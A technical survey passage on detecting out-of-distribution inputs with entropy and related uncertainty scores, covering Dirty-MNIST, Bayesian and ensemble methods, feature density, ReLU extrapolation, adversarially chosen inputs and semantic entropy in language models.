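In *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) introduced Dirty-MNIST, a data set with real ambiguity instead of added noise. It extends MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. To make an ambiguous digit, they used a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. They mixed the lists of two different digits and decoded the mixture. They then drew several labels for each new image at random from the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of digit classifiers. They removed images on which the ensemble had high mutual information, because these were mostly junk. Dirty-MNIST has 120,000 training images, half of them generated this way and half ordinary digits.

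Mukhoti and colleagues trained three kinds of network on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes ambiguous ones, and used Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, as the unfamiliar data. Entropy had an AUROC of 83% to 84% with all three networks, because clothing and ambiguous digits often had similar entropy. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same pair of data sets to test detection when the familiar data is noisy.

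### Why clean benchmarks hide the problem

Predictive entropy is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. If a data set has almost no ambiguous images, expected entropy is low for nearly all familiar inputs, so high predictive entropy is a good sign that an input is unfamiliar. On clean CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales found that the differential entropy of a Prior Network had an AUROC only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than that of its ordinary entropy.

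The overall AUROC depends heavily on the share of ambiguous images. AUROC averages over pairs of inputs, so the figure for Dirty-MNIST is the mean of the AUROCs for clear and ambiguous digits. If entropy separated every clear digit from every picture of clothing, an overall AUROC of 84% would mean 68% for ambiguous digits. If only 5% of the digits were ambiguous, the same two figures would give an overall AUROC of 98.4%, which would almost hide the detector's equally poor performance on ambiguous digits.

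Standard test sets contain few ambiguous images. For *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), researchers inspected the 300 highest-entropy images among MNIST's 10,000 test images and judged only 18 potentially ambiguous, and only a few of those clearly so. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) points out that MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet have carefully checked labels, whereas in practice inattention, limited expertise and cost-saving lead to labelling errors. Some images are ambiguous even to the most careful expert. MNIST therefore understates the problem, though Dirty-MNIST, where half the images are ambiguous by design, probably exaggerates it for most uses.

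### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of score, because a classifier trained only to separate its own classes learns to predict labels, not where an input comes from. As a result, ambiguous familiar inputs get high entropy and some unfamiliar inputs get low entropy, so the test misclassifies both.

They tested the first kind on ImageNet-1K, where many photographs show objects from several classes but each has only one official label. Human annotations from earlier work identified these multi-label images. The classifiers ranged from a ResNet-18 to a very large transformer pretrained on images from across the internet. Average uncertainty was much higher for multi-label images than for other familiar ones. Scores based on the logits separated multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images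 from new classes, with an AUROC of only about 60%.

The test uses the hardest familiar images by design, so it does not measure how well entropy works on ImageNet as a whole. But it shows that the problem in Dirty-MNIST also occurs in ordinary photographs, including with much larger networks.

One remedy is to add a class for "none of these". Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. As with outlier exposure, the result depended on whether the outliers in training resembled those in the test.

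Li and colleagues conclude that using a supervised classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally flawed. Their argument shows that no amount of training on familiar classes guarantees detection. But a score can still be useful if uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity usually occur together, as they do when an unfamiliar image lacks the features the network learned. Their argument is therefore strongest where familiar inputs are often ambiguous.

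### Whether epistemic uncertainty solves the problem

Mutual information looks like the natural replacement for entropy, since it ignores ambiguity on which all members of an ensemble agree. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with five small networks trained on points along a line. Both labels occurred in two regions, and a gap between them contained no training data. Predictive entropy was high in the ambiguous regions and in the gap, while mutual information was high only in the gap.

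Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty measures how well the data determine the model, not whether an input is familiar. With unlimited training data, the distribution over weights shrinks to a single setting, so mutual information is zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. To test this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to features from a ResNet-18, with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. As they added training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

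*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an even simpler case. Suppose there are only two possible hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input. Once there is enough familiar data to identify the correct one, epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including far from the data. Epistemic uncertainty can detect unfamiliar inputs only if the hypotheses that remain plausible after training agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

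Gaussian processes, Bayesian models that put probabilities directly on functions, meet that condition under common settings, where data reduce uncertainty only near the observed points. Li and colleagues' argument therefore applies to models in which familiar data determine the predictions everywhere, such as their single linear layer, but not to all Bayesian models. For neural networks, the outcome depends on the design. D'Angelo and Henning found that several common designs, studied in the limit of infinite width, give uncertainties that don't follow the distribution of the training data.

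If the argument is right in practice, Bayesian methods should help most when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained digit classifiers on small samples of MNIST and tested them on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Training digits | Entropy, ordinary network | Predictive entropy, Bayesian network | Mutual information, Bayesian network |
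|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.4 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| 1,000 | 68.0 | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| 5,000 | 79.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The Bayesian network's advantage in entropy shrank from 31 points to 15. Part of the advantage may come from better classification, since with 500 digits the Bayesian network was right 92.6% of the time and the ordinary one 84.2%. Mutual information also did slightly worse than predictive entropy at every size. It did far worse on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images and networks pretrained on ImageNet. Its AUROC for pictures of textures was 56.4%, compared with 96.9% for predictive entropy.

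Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same weakness in deep ensembles. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200 and tested nine sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives FPR@95 in percent, so lower is better:

| Score | Mean over nine sets | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 62.1 | 59.2 |
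| Predictive entropy, ensemble | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Expected entropy, ensemble | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 78.8 | 90.1 |
| Average energy, ensemble | 43.4 | 40.1 |

Mutual information was a much worse score than the entropy of a single network. The decomposition suggests why: predictive entropy cannot exceed $\ln K$, so mutual information cannot exceed $\ln K$ minus the expected entropy. Most unfamiliar images made each network uncertain on its own, which kept this limit low. For example, if two members give (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), they favour different classes, but their mutual information is only 0.02 nats. The exception was ImageNet-O, the set chosen for confident errors, where mutual information was the best score.

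These results don't fit the usual names for the two parts. Expected entropy is supposed to represent ambiguity in familiar inputs, yet it accounted for most of the success in detecting unfamiliar ones. Xia and Bouganis therefore offer another explanation, that ensembles help because each network is an imperfect detector and averaging reduces errors that the networks do not share. This would also explain why averaging a better score, the energy, worked best.

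### Criticism of the decomposition

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but question what the parts measure. Suppose a learner knows nothing about the probability of "cat" in a two-class problem, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Mutual information is then only 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69, and expected entropy is 0.50, although one would expect epistemic uncertainty to be at its maximum. Mutual information is highest when the learner is sure that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, as in the ensemble whose members are certain of opposite labels, even though that learner has ruled out every value in between. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

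They also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before training, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, nothing is left for aleatoric uncertainty, even when the labels are noisy. In their experiments, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as training data increased in three of four cases, although by definition more data should not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

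The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depended on the method. Classifiers trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were then tested on random polygons. A Bayesian approximation attributed almost all of the added uncertainty to the epistemic part, while a deep ensemble attributed it to both parts. Disagreement between ensemble members may still help detect unfamiliar inputs, but tests have to show that it does, because labeling it "epistemic" doesn't guarantee it.

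### Feature density as a companion to entropy

Mukhoti and colleagues propose leaving entropy to measure ambiguity and adding a second score for unfamiliarity. After training, they take the feature vectors $h$ of the training images and fit one Gaussian distribution to each class, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. The density of a new feature vector is

$$q(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

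where $\pi_k$ is the share of training images in class $k$. A low density means that few training images had similar features. The two scores together lead to three decisions, with thresholds that can come from the training images alone:

| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| High density | Familiar and clear | Familiar but ambiguous |
| Low density | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |

The method fails if the network gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, a problem known as feature collapse. To prevent it, Mukhoti and colleagues use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so help preserve differences between images. They also use spectral normalization, which limits how far a layer can stretch the distances between them. Of the three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, only the ResNet-18 had both. These are the AUROC figures in percent, with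 clothing as the unfamiliar data:

| Network | Entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2 | 71.4 |
| VGG-16 | 84.0 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 83.0 | 99.9 |

Density can thus detect unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly where entropy does poorly, but it can also do worse than entropy if the features are unsuitable. Li and colleagues give an example of unsuitable features in a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. That task doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. A score closely related to density, the distance to the nearest class mean adjusted for the spread of the features, detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

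Even the exact density of familiar inputs can rank inputs badly. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones are from a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density of familiar inputs is lower at −3 than at 2, so ranking by density makes −3 more suspicious, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. This ranking has an AUROC of 86%, whereas ranking larger numbers as more suspicious gives 92%. Li and colleagues use this example to argue that detection requires some assumption about the unfamiliar inputs as well as a good model of the familiar ones.

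### Where entropy is good enough

On data with clean labels, the gain from replacing entropy is modest. Mukhoti and colleagues compared several scores on a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, again by AUROC in percent:

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Feature density, one network | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Predictive entropy, five networks | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
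| Mutual information, five networks | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

Entropy from one network is within 4 points of the best score in every column, and it doesn't need extra networks or a model of the features. Predictive entropy from the ensemble is the best score for CIFAR-100.

An operator may also want to reject ambiguous inputs. If a detector is meant to pass doubtful cases to a person, it should pass on a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Malinin and Gales measured how well different scores find CIFAR-10 images that the classifier has mislabelled. With the Prior Network, entropy did slightly better than differential entropy, with an AUROC of 92.1% compared with 90.9%, although differential entropy is better at disregarding ambiguity.

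The distinction matters more when the response depends on the cause of the uncertainty. In active learning, a developer pays to label only the images that should teach the classifier most. Labelling unfamiliar images helps, but labelling ambiguous ones mostly wastes money. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five images with the highest score, based on either feature density or entropy. When all the available images were clear digits, the classifier needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy with feature density and 245 with entropy. They then used a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. The classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels with feature density, but never got much above 50% with entropy.

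## When unfamiliar inputs receive confident predictions

An entropy detector misses an unfamiliar input when the classifier gives nearly all the probability to one trained class. A miss can do more harm than a false alarm on an ambiguous digit, because no person checks the input and the system acts on a label that cannot be right. Misses can happen when the input shares features with a trained class, when the network extrapolates far beyond its data, or when someone has chosen the input to look familiar. Rounding and chance differences between training runs also play a part.

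### How often detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, including ResNets, transformers and recent convolutional networks. Detectors using the MSP, the largest logit, the energy score or entropy had an average FPR@95 of over 60%, so they accepted most of the unfamiliar images.

Some kinds of image, such as the striped patterns in the Textures collection, are harder still. Every score did about as well as guessing on them, and the classifier was just as certain about stripes as it was about ImageNet photographs. A plausible reason is that ImageNet includes zebras and other striped things, so the classifier treats stripes as strong evidence for a trained class.

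Li and colleagues found even higher error rates for text. They tested BART, a language network trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, on sentence pairs from two other collections. The FPR@95 was above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI. A random score would give 95%, so detection was no better than guessing on SNLI and little better on QNLI. However, many of the confident answers on SNLI may be correct, because the task is the same three-way choice applied to other sentences. They count as misses only if a change of conditions makes an input unfamiliar. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which the three labels do not describe.

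The worst figures for photographs come from ImageNet-O. Mukhoti and colleagues tested three networks on it, singly and in ensembles of three. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Network | Entropy | Energy | Feature density | Predictive entropy, ensemble | Mutual information, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.4 | 51.2 | 55.5 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 50.4 | 54.9 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 58.0 |
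| VGG-16 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 51.9 | 56.6 |

Entropy does about as well as guessing for all three. But ImageNet-O contains only photographs chosen because they led to confident errors, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

VGG-16 does no better on these photographs than the ResNet-50 used to choose them, even though the two networks have different designs. If confident errors were peculiar to each network, VGG-16 should have recovered much of its usual performance. The photographs evidently contain something that misleads networks of several designs.

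### Features shared with a trained class

Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned only to tell trucks from cars and may confidently call a dog a truck. Suppose the network computes two features, but the last layer uses only the first. The logit for "truck" is twice that feature, and the logit for "car" is minus twice the feature. A truck with features (1, 0) gets logits of 2 and −2, which give a probability of 0.98 for "truck" and an entropy of 0.09 nats. A dog with features (1, 50) gets the same probabilities and entropy, even if no training image had a second feature near 50.

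A score based on the density of the training features would flag this dog. If the network instead gave the dog a truck's features, (1, 0), which is called feature collapse, that score would fail too, as would any other score computed from the last layer's features.

To estimate the overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to train on, so they treat the classifier's result as the best that any feature-based detector could do. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of 100%, even with the largest network they tried. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The error did shrink as networks grew, but very slowly.

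The best practical detectors performed well below this linear classifier, so the features contain much of the information the detectors need, but the detectors don't isolate it. Li and colleagues showed this with a score based on distance from the class means. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average when they kept only the most useful directions in feature space, but they needed unfamiliar examples to find those directions. The directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals.

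The residual connections and spectral normalization that Mukhoti and colleagues use against feature collapse are meant to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between images. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with feature vectors $h(x_1)$ and $h(x_2)$, the condition is

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

where $d$ is a distance between images and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The lower limit stops the network from giving different images the same features, and the upper limit stops small changes to an image from having large effects. On ImageNet-O, these measures helped somewhat. Feature density reached 59% and 63% with the two residual networks, compared with 52% with VGG-16, which has neither protection.

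Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied a related failure, in which a classifier confidently mislabels an image of a trained class under changed conditions. They point out that, for small changes in the features, the MSP responds to only one direction in feature space. A ViT-B/16 transformer has 768 features, so small movements in the other 767 directions leave the MSP almost unchanged. The same is true of entropy and any other smooth single-number score. This insensitivity matters if the other directions contain evidence of an error.

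Their method, CANARY, tests for that evidence. It removes the main directions of variation in the training features from each feature vector, measures how far the remainder lies from those of training images in the predicted class, and combines this distance with the MSP. Across five networks and 77 sets of altered or unusual images, it equalled or beat the MSP's AUROC in 379 of 385 comparisons. But the gains were small. The average AUROC for finding errors rose from 85.4% to 85.5% on ViT-B/16 and from 83.2% to 84.1% on EfficientNet-B4, the network where the MSP was weakest. Shin and Kim also state that CANARY cannot catch an image that is truly typical of the wrong class, which is a case of feature collapse with familiar classes.

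### Extrapolation in ReLU networks

An input that lacks the learned features tends to produce small logits, which raises entropy. But a network can produce very large logits far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this happens in almost every direction for a large family of networks.

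A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any given image, some units are active and the rest output zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network does nothing but take weighted sums and add constants, so its logits are an affine function of the image:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

The matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class. When the image moves into another region, different units become active, and that region has its own $V$ and $a$. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

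Now multiply every pixel value of an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The image moves along a straight line, or ray. It can't leave a region and come back later, because convexity would put the whole stretch in between inside that region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit for class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

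Let $c$ be the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$. Its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq c} e^{-\alpha (v_c - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (a_c - a_j)}}$$

Every $(v_c-v_j)\cdot x$ is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows. The probability of class $c$ then tends to one and the entropy tends to zero. The proof requires that no two classes have identical rows of $V$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Ties for the largest $v_k\cdot x$ can still occur, but only in a negligible set of directions.

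Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.83 nats, but logits ten times larger, 20, 10 and 0, have only 0.0005. Dividing the larger logits by a temperature of 10 would bring the entropy back to 0.83. Ten times further along the ray, the entropy at that temperature would be 0.0005 again, so any fixed temperature only moves the confident predictions further out.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as the usual kinds of pooling. It doesn't cover transformers, whose attention and normalization layers are not piecewise affine.

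Ensembles do not fully solve the problem. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) considers what happens when one input feature grows without limit while the others stay fixed. If every logit of every member keeps changing as that feature grows, the MSP, the predictive entropy and the mutual information all converge to fixed values. Beyond some distance, moving the input further away no longer makes it look less familiar by these measures.

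The fixed value can be high. If two members become certain of opposite classes, their predictive entropy settles at 0.69 nats, and a detector could still flag the input, but if they become certain of the same class, it settles at zero. *Know Your Limits* (2020), a first version of the paper, concluded that ensembles also approach full certainty, but it assumed that each class probability only rises or only falls as a feature grows. In experiments with points in a plane, Ulmer and Cinà found large open areas of constant uncertainty for single networks and ordinary ensembles. The effect was weaker in an ensemble trained to encourage differences between its members.

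Limits on pixel values do little to prevent confident predictions on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because a pixel value can't exceed full brightness and so nobody can move an image arbitrarily far along a ray. To test how far the networks had to extrapolate, they scaled up images of random noise until the top probability reached 99.9%. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, but 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers brought those values back within the range, the networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a top probability above 95%.

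The reply is weaker for other kinds of data. Ulmer and Cinà were concerned with hospital records, where a measurement may have no natural upper limit and a misplaced decimal point can make it ten times too large.

Even so, extrapolation along a ray probably explains few of the misses on ordinary photographs, because an unfamiliar photograph is not a scaled-up version of a familiar one. Pearce and colleagues attributed more of the errors in their tests to shared features than to extrapolation.

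Some classifiers provably become uncertain far from their data. Hein and colleagues consider a radial basis function network, in which every training image $x_l$ contributes to the logits by an amount that fades with distance:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

If $r$ is the distance to the nearest training image, no two logits can differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$, where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights $w_{kl}$ of any two classes. The gaps between logits therefore vanish with distance, whereas IsoMax's distance-based logits keep a gap however far away the input lies. For $K$ classes, every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

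$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 at any distance above 2.64. Hein and colleagues describe a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Different answers from different training runs

Two networks trained on the same data can disagree about an unfamiliar input, so whether entropy flags it can depend on the training run. Compare an unfamiliar input with an ambiguous familiar one, using an ensemble of two networks:

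| | Unfamiliar input | Ambiguous familiar input |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, network A | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Posterior, network B | (0.51, 0.49) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Entropy, network A | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Entropy, network B | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Predictive entropy, ensemble | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 0.19 | 0 |

Network B correctly ranks the unfamiliar input as less familiar, while network A ranks it as far more familiar.

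Mukhoti and colleagues show in their Proposition 5.2 that some member of an ensemble must behave as network A does here, and they give a lower bound on the gap in entropy. Suppose two inputs have predictive entropies that differ by at most $\epsilon$, while the mutual information of the first is higher by more than $\delta$. The members' average entropy must then be lower for the first input by more than $\delta-\epsilon$, so at least one member's entropy must also be lower by more than that amount.

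The proposition concerns two particular inputs and guarantees only one such member, so it cannot be used to estimate how often single networks fail. It also matters only where members disagree. For most of the unfamiliar images that Xia and Bouganis tested, mutual information was low because each network was uncertain on its own.

How much the training run matters in practice is visible in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, which repeated the training with each loss five times, using different random seeds. The table gives the AUROC of entropy in percent for the CIFAR-10 networks, with the standard deviation between runs:

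| Loss | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.4 ± 3.4 | 86.2 ± 0.5 |
| Focal loss | 87.6 ± 3.2 | 86.4 ± 0.6 |
| Mean absolute error | 91.6 ± 1.0 | 86.2 ± 0.2 |
| Brier loss | 93.8 ± 0.5 | 86.8 ± 0.2 |
| Generative cross-entropy | 94.9 ± 1.3 | 87.2 ± 0.1 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, results vary about seven times as much on house numbers as on CIFAR-100. *Generative Cross-Entropy* reports that in some runs the network confidently labelled house numbers as one of the CIFAR-10 classes, which they do not resemble. Testing only one network could therefore make entropy look several points better or worse than it is on average.

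The paper's own loss divides the probability of the correct class by the total probability the network gives that class across the training batch. Giving a class high probability for every image therefore doesn't lower the loss, and the paper credits this for the more stable detection. That can't be the whole explanation, because detection with the Brier loss, which treats each image separately, varied even less between runs and was only about a point worse. Five runs are also too few to measure a standard deviation precisely.

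### Probabilities that leave nothing to rank

A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, so confident predictions for unfamiliar inputs would be harmless if familiar inputs always received even more confident ones. But the largest probability is exactly 1.0 for some familiar and some unfamiliar inputs, so the detector can't rank one above the other. Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026), in *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, call this saturation and, following Pearce and colleagues, list it among the reasons that softmax scores fail.

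In theory a softmax probability is always below 1, but rounding can make it exactly 1. With standard 32-bit numbers, this happens when the top logit exceeds the only other logit near it by about 17. With 16-bit numbers, a gap of about 8 is enough. Suppose the largest probability rounds to 1 for 80% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. When a detector using the MSP compares a familiar input with an unfamiliar one, it can do no better than chance if both round to 1, and it ranks them in the wrong order if only the unfamiliar one does. Its AUROC therefore cannot exceed 82%, however well it ranks the remaining pairs.

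Entropy can still distinguish inputs after the MSP has rounded to 1, because it also uses the small probabilities, and a computer stores numbers near zero much more precisely than numbers near 1. At a lead of 17, the computed MSP is 1, but the computed entropy is still about 0.0000007 nats and continues to fall as the lead grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it reaches zero only at a lead of about 100. The logits do not saturate, so the energy score and the largest logit can still separate such inputs. However, the remaining differences may not be related to familiarity.

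Jiwani and colleagues trained a language network to find biomarkers in clinical notes, and it gave probabilities near 1 to both a right and a wrong answer. In a note about breast cancer, where "ER" stands for estrogen receptor, a biomarker, the network gave "biomarker" a probability of 1.000. In a note about a patient with chest pain who was "admitted to ER", the letters mean emergency room, but the network still gave "biomarker" a probability of 0.999. The entropy for the wrong answer was 0.008 nats, so a threshold could separate the two only by relying on the third decimal place.

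They found more useful evidence in the neighbouring words. Near the real biomarker, the model also gave words such as "positive" and "carcinoma" a small probability of belonging to a biomarker's name, while near the emergency room it did this for no other word. A second model that used such patterns removed between 50% and 90% of false positives across several clinical networks. This mistake involves a familiar abbreviation with two meanings rather than a new class, but the remedy would also work on unfamiliar text if the probabilities of neighbouring words differed between correct and mistaken predictions.

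### Inputs chosen to look familiar

Entropy is much less reliable when someone chooses inputs in order to get a confident prediction. Hein and colleagues measured this with two kinds of image. They altered noise images slightly to raise the network's confidence, and they altered familiar images slightly so that the network would mislabel them. The table gives the AUROC of the MSP in percent, for ordinary training and for a defence called ACET:

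| Training data | Chosen noise, ordinary | Chosen noise, ACET | Altered familiar images, ordinary | Altered familiar images, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.1 | 99.2 | 35.8 | 69.2 |
| House numbers | 0.4 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 3.4 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 1.0 | 26.7 |

An AUROC near zero is much worse than guessing. It means the network was almost always more confident about the chosen noise than about real images from the classes it was trained on. The top probability on this noise averaged 1.000 for all four training sets, so the entropy of these predictions was close to zero.

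ACET trains the network to give uniform predictions on noise, using the most confidently classified image it can find near each noise image. This search matters because a simpler version of the defence, which trains on the noise images themselves, can fail almost completely on images very close to them. The simpler version brought the AUROC on ordinary noise to 100% with all four training sets. On chosen noise it did equally well for digits, but its AUROC was only 6.2% for house numbers, 3.2% for CIFAR-10 and 1.5% for CIFAR-100.

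Test error with ACET stayed within about half a percentage point of that with ordinary training. ACET reduced the share of scaled noise images with a top probability above 95% from nearly all to none for digits and CIFAR-100, 3% for CIFAR-10 and 50% for house numbers. But it did not help with new classes that resemble the trained ones. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on CIFAR-100 images, AUROC was 85.6% with ordinary training and 85.2% with ACET.

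Another defence is to check whether a prediction stays the same under small, harmless changes to the input, such as a slight rotation or blur. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared this check with the MSP in 201 evaluations. The check separated deliberately altered images from originals with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for the MSP. On unaltered images, it was worse than the MSP at finding misclassifications for every type of network, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation for the convolutional networks. They recommend the check only where there is reason to think that the confidence is misleading. Someone who knows about the check can still choose inputs that pass it, but far fewer of their attempts succeed.

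The check depends on wrong predictions being unstable, and they often are not. In networks trained on retinal scans, Kalita and Singh found many wrong predictions that stayed the same under all the changes, partly because the classes had different proportions in the training and test data. Correcting for this closed about 40% of the gap between stability and accuracy, and the rest remained even when they trained the whole network on retinal scans.

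All these results measure robustness against particular searches, and a better search might find inputs that the tests missed. A provable bound would cover every input within some distance. One way to get such a bound is to limit how fast the logits can change. Suppose that moving an image by a distance $\epsilon$ changes the vector of logits by at most $L\epsilon$. The gap between two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$, the same relation that Kalita and Singh use to show when a small change cannot alter the predicted class. If the prediction at a noise image is uniform over $K$ classes, the largest probability anywhere within $\epsilon$ of that image is at most

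$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\sqrt{2}L\epsilon}}$$

With ten classes, this limit is 0.23 if $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ is 1, so the entropy is still high. If $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ is 10, the limit is 0.9996 and rules out almost nothing. The bound is useful only for networks whose logits change slowly. Hein and colleagues noted in 2018 that robustness guarantees were reasonable only for small networks.

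## Entropy in language models

A language model that generates text is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. At each step, it outputs a posterior over the vocabulary and draws a token from it to add to the text. There is therefore one Shannon entropy, called the token entropy, per step instead of one per input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the token entropy can range from 0 to 11.5 nats.

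The usual score for a whole answer is the average entropy of its tokens, which can hide high entropy at the one token that matters. If nine tokens of an answer are certain and the tenth, a date, has an entropy of 1.5 nats, the average is 0.15 nats. An answer with an entropy of 0.2 nats at every token scores higher, although no single token was very uncertain.

### Different wordings and fluent errors

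A model asked for the capital of France may begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". The first token then has high entropy, although every continuation leads to the same answer. Token entropy adds together uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about its wording, which *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) distinguishes.

Prediction entropy can be low even when the answer is wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that chose option D on a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, with a token entropy of 0.000. Small models often reply with only two to five tokens, each with a probability above 0.999, so an entropy threshold can barely separate right answers from wrong ones.

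Five further samples from the same model gave D, A, B, D and C, which the paper presents as proof that the uncertainty is at the level of answers. But if D had a probability above 0.999, nearly every sample would have been D. The samples probably came from different settings, such as a higher temperature, so the example shows how much the result depends on those settings.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, removed the effect of wording by computing entropy over meanings. Their method has three steps:

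1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute their entropy. A discrete version, for models that don't reveal their probabilities, uses each group's share of the samples.

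Suppose ten samples answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" as follows:

| Answer | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |

The entropy over the five wordings is 1.56 nats. The two meanings have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, so the discrete semantic entropy is 0.61. The other 0.95 nats come from the choice of words within each meaning. If all five wordings had named Canberra, the entropy over wordings would still be 1.56, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

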